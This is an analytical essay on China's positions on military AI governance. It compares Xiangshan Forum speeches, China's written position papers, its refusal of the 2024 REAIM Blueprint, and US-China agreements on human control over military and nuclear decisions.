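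In 2026, Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general and diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, made more practical proposals at a session on AI safety governance. He said that governments should set clear red lines for military use and that multinational AI companies working in conflict areas should undergo security audits. He also wanted to know who had developed a system, who was using it and why. These demands would at least give inspectors something to check, but Feng and Shen do not report him saying where the red lines should be.

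### Unequal access

Delegates said in 2019 that AI was widening the technological gap between powerful countries and the rest. In 2025, Chen Zhimin blamed the gap on a few developed countries and companies that monopolise core resources and restrict access to technology for political and economic reasons. He proposed open-source AI, which others can download and adapt, and cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example of how it lowers the cost of entry. His complaint about restricted access resembles Dong Jun's 2024 remark about national security restrictions on new technologies.

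Vladimir Norov, a former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China and Russia, said in 2026 that AI must not become an exclusive club for a few countries. He called the technology gap a security problem in itself.

Chinese speakers are right that the gap exists, but they wrongly place China on the disadvantaged side. Chu describes China and the United States as the world's two largest AI powers, so a club of the leading countries would include China. Access to civilian models also does not give a poor country the sensors, communications and trained staff that a modern army needs. The gap does not always favour rich countries, because cheap drones give weaker forces weapons they could not previously afford. Lauber said these drones were changing the nature of warfare.

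Open-source models are also harder to control. Armed groups can download the same models as governments, and nobody can easily answer Al Ketbi's questions about who is using a model and why. A state may reasonably want both wide access for development and tight limits on weapons, but the speakers who asked for both did not explain how to reconcile them.

The officials from developing countries whom Chu quoted in 2026 raised other concerns. Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, said the urgent question was how to build an international order, not who would be the most powerful. Ali talked about speed and disinformation. Chinese state media gave more attention to unequal access, a complaint that suits Beijing's argument against American technology restrictions.

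### Rules made at the UN

In 2024 Chen Xiaodong said that the UN should play the central role in global security governance, but he did not apply this to military AI. Song did in 2025. In *China Daily*, Li quoted Song as saying that the governance of military AI "has become a fundamental consensus", while two months later Jiang reported him as saying that it must be a fundamental consensus and that it belonged under the UN. Jiang's version is more believable, because states were still arguing about both the rules and where to make them. In 2026 Xie also called for the UN to be the main channel.

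Zhao Weibin gave the fullest reasons that year. She complained of too much "soft law" (declarations that bind nobody) and too little "hard law" (treaties). She was talking about space and cyberspace, but Pei reported that several experts saw the same problem across new fields of technology. She also warned against letting discriminatory or exclusive rules replace ones that all states accept. She named no example, but the Seoul summit of September 2024 is an obvious candidate for at least the complaint about soft law. It took place outside the UN, and 61 countries backed a document there that China and others did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*.

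The case for the UN is that every country has a seat there, including those these weapons might be used against. Rules written by a smaller group may not bind the states that matter most. But the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva work by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement. Listeners therefore can't tell from a state's speeches whether it supports the UN route sincerely or because it expects the talks to fail.

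Guo said an agreement on military AI would be hard to verify wherever it was negotiated. Nuclear arms control has established treaties and ways of checking compliance. AI changes quickly, has many civilian uses and comes from many developers, so inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a state had broken an agreement. They can count missile silos, but a drone may look the same before and after a software update that lets it choose its own targets.

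David Santoro, head of the Pacific Forum, an American research institute, concluded in 2026 that arms control for AI was not yet possible and that dialogue was the best option for now. That conclusion is too pessimistic if it applies to every kind of rule. States could promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, for example, without first agreeing on how to inspect each other's software, though they would largely have to trust each other to comply.

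## Did China's formal positions match what its speakers said?

China's written positions and its speakers at the forum agree on the main points: people should control weapons, no country should use AI to dominate others, and the UN should be at the centre of rule-making. The written positions are more detailed, and they show that "human control" can mean much less than it seems to. China's conduct fits its words less well. Three days before Dong Jun's keynote, it declined to endorse a set of principles on military AI that closely resembled its own. Its written positions favour the UN, but its most notable agreements on military AI have been with the United States.

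### The Seoul summit

The second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea organised it with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain. It ended with a twenty-paragraph "Blueprint for Action", which The Readable's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024) prints in full. Under the blueprint, people remain responsible for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. States should also maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The text does not define "appropriate".

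It is firmer on nuclear weapons. States should keep people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use such weapons. The word "informing" extends the principle beyond the leader's order to the warnings and analysis the leader receives beforehand. A program that warns a commander of incoming missiles would need human involvement too.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number of states supporting the Blueprint at 61 in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, included China among roughly 30 states that sent a government representative but did not back the text. India and Israel also did not back it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. Fortune's headline for an AFP report, *China refuses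 to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates the force of the Blueprint, which could not ban anything because it is not legally binding and sets no penalties.

### Why China declined

China gave no public reason for the refusal at the time. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China had sent a delegation to explain its principles and would stay "open and constructive". At the ministers' roundtable, China pointed to its own Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

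The foundation offers two explanations. Some observers suspect that Beijing wants to put AI into its forces as quickly as possible and is wary of any framework that might slow that work down, especially while American restrictions limit its supply of advanced chips. The foundation also thinks China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West.

The first explanation is weak because a non-binding text would have slowed China down very little. One paragraph of the Blueprint stresses that work on responsible use should not hamper research and innovation, and the United States endorsed the Blueprint and went on building military AI. The second explanation fits China's other statements better, but it does not explain why China endorsed the 2023 "call to action" from the first REAIM summit in The Hague, which also took place outside the UN.

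Part of the explanation may therefore lie in the 2024 additions, which Lee says include the passage on nuclear weapons. Its wording closely follows the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. China may not have wanted to adopt an American formula for its own nuclear forces. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House had previously disclosed that China had refused to commit to limits.

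Another paragraph calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. It adds that these measures should not undermine fair access to AI outside the military, but a government subject to American chip controls could still have read the paragraph as endorsing those controls. Both explanations are inferences from the text, and China has confirmed neither.

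### What China has proposed in writing

China set out its views in four main texts between 2021 and 2025. None of them binds China or anyone else.

In a 2021 position paper, China asked states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to use it to seek absolute military advantage. It submitted the paper under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper covers military AI in general, including strategy, ethics, research and international cooperation.

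The 2022 working paper, for the same Geneva talks, deals only with autonomous weapons. In it, China divided them into "unacceptable" weapons, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It is the only one of the four texts with anything like a test that a lawyer could apply to a particular weapon.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is mostly about civilian AI and repeats the request for prudence in military use.

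The fourth text is China's 2025 submission to the UN. It responded to a General Assembly resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea, two of the organisers in Seoul, had proposed. China was thus willing to answer at the UN a question it had not been willing to settle in Seoul. The submission has five principles:

- **Prudence and responsibility.** States may build legitimate defences, but they should not use AI to pursue absolute military superiority or to damage the reasonable security interests of others.
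- **People first.** Humans bear final responsibility, and people must control the weapon systems concerned.
- **AI for good.** Military AI should help to keep the peace, comply with humanitarian law and reduce accidental casualties.
- **Agile governance.** States should assess risks early, train their personnel and limit proliferation without obstructing innovation or peaceful use.
- **Multilateralism.** The UN should play its due role, and the eventual framework should have broad participation and consensus.

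China also suggested a system for testing and assessing risks, with different rules for different classes of AI. Each country would write its own laws to suit its circumstances.

Most of China's position would have fitted into the Blueprint. China's wording on weapons is even firmer than the Blueprint's, since it calls for human control, while the Blueprint calls only for "appropriate" human involvement. But the Blueprint has no equivalent of China's rule against seeking absolute superiority, and none of China's five principles mentions nuclear weapons.

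The speeches at the forum were consistent with these texts but left out most of their content, including the call for restraint in military AI that China had been making for almost three years.

### What the 2022 criteria would forbid

Suppose an army launches an attack drone to search a stretch of road for armoured vehicles. The drone's software selects and strikes a target without human approval, but an operator can call the drone back at any time until it strikes. This is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. China's 2022 paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons.

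| Characteristic | Meaning | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Probably not, because the operator can intervene |
| No termination | Once it has started, nobody can stop it | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets | No, if it reliably attacks only military vehicles |
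| Evolution | It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected | No, if its software stays fixed during the mission |

The drone has one of the five characteristics, or two on a strict view of autonomy. A weapon must presumably have all five to count as unacceptable, so the drone would not count. If one were enough, the definition would make no sense, because it would cover every rifle on the grounds of lethality alone, as well as ordinary artillery shells, which are lethal and cannot be stopped in flight.

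The definition would forbid a weapon that kills indiscriminately, that no one can switch off and that keeps gaining new abilities on its own. Few commanders would want such a weapon, since it could just as easily attack their own troops. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a ban would add little.

The drone must still pass the more demanding test of being acceptable. Under the 2022 paper, acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. The weapons must also comply with humanitarian law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A drone that often mistook buses for troop carriers would fail the test even if its operator could recall it.

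If the enemy jams the drone's radio link, the operator can no longer recall it, so it no longer fits the paper's "acceptable" category. It doesn't fit the "unacceptable" category either, because it still attacks only vehicles and does not teach itself anything. The paper has no clear rule for a weapon between the two categories, although jamming is routine in modern war and is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

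Even with a working link, an operator who is watching several drones may have no time to recall one before it strikes. The operator has then approved the mission but not the specific target. When Chinese speakers at the forum call for human control, they may mean only this kind of approval. The Red Cross proposal described earlier is stricter, because it would ban the drone if it targeted people instead of vehicles, even if an operator could recall it.

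### The Lima statement, the UN votes and the next REAIM summit

Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi accepted part of what China had declined to endorse there. He and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that states should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Both governments published these points.

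Each side got some of its own language into the statement. The nuclear commitment was an American aim, and "prudent and responsible" comes almost word for word from China's 2021 paper. The nuclear sentence is narrower than the Blueprint's because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the actions that inform it. A state could comply and still let software judge whether an attack was under way, as long as a person gave the final order.

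At the UN, large majorities continued to support talks on autonomous weapons. China abstained in November 2023, when the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on them. The second passed the Assembly on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and created a new UN forum to discuss the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). These totals don't show how China voted, but a vote for more discussion would not have committed it to a treaty.

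The REAIM process lost support. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed the final document. China again did not endorse it, and this time neither did the United States. The US decision weakens the idea that China was objecting to an American project, at least by 2026.

### The 2026 meetings with Trump

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, a week after that year's Xiangshan Forum. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two steps but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"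 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such communication could help if an uncrewed vehicle malfunctioned near a warship. But neither the channel nor the planned memorandum limits what either military may build or use.

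Xi told Trump at the White House that the two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, as Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

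AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes two descriptions of the agreement by Bessent. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He later said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is far weaker. It would permit the recallable drone, and it would also let an officer order an offensive and leave the choice of every target to software, because a human would still have launched the operation.

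Bessent gave an American account of what Xi accepted. It is believable because it fits both Xi's remark in September and China's written positions. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

These meetings fit awkwardly with China's case for making rules at the UN. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at an event at Tsinghua University in Beijing that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe, according to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*. Beijing has not contradicted itself outright, because talks between the two powers can contribute to UN rules later. But developing countries that heard Chinese speakers promise them an equal voice may still notice that they were not at the meetings.

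### Does China practise the restraint it asks for?

China is building military AI, and critics charge that it does so while urging restraint on others. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI plays a central part. Xi told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines appeared in Beijing's military parade in September 2025.

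Purchasing records are better evidence than slogans. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that Chinese military bodies and state defence companies awarded in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, electronic warfare, target recognition and tools that predict when equipment will break down. The paper estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old, and the researchers could not see secret contracts, so it is weak evidence of the PLA's spending in 2026.

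PLA writings also show doubts about military AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which Chinese defence experts expected AI to matter a great deal in war but worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Some of the caution in China's official papers may therefore be sincere. However, the journal articles are not policy, and engineers who complain that a system is unreliable usually want to improve it.

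None of this breaks the rules China has proposed. China has never asked states to stop developing military AI, and its 2025 principles expressly allow legitimate defence. They rule out only the pursuit of "absolute" superiority. No government would admit to pursuing that, and rivals would not agree on what counts as "absolute". It is therefore fairer to criticise China for writing rules that would barely restrict its own programmes than to accuse it of hypocrisy.

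### The Chinese reply and American conduct

The Chinese side replies that mistrust and America's pursuit of military advantage stand in the way of agreement. There is good evidence for the claim about military advantage. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks. Officials in Beijing can reasonably conclude that Washington wants to stay ahead whatever the two presidents agree.

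American military policy is no stricter than China's on the drone in the example. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires that the weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no category of weapon, so senior officials could approve the drone after testing and review. That year the Pentagon also started the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, citing China's larger forces.

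The United States has also moved away from international statements it once supported. It endorsed the Blueprint in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 it declined to endorse the REAIM document in A Coruña. It is more open than China in that it publishes its directive, so outsiders can compare American weapons with a written rule. China has published no comparable instructions to the PLA on how much control an operator must have.

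Mistrust explains only part of the deadlock. A country can reasonably refuse limits that nobody can verify, because a rival might cheat. But that is a poor reason to refuse the declaration in Seoul, which was non-binding and would not have required China to give up any weapons. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though relations between their countries were strained.
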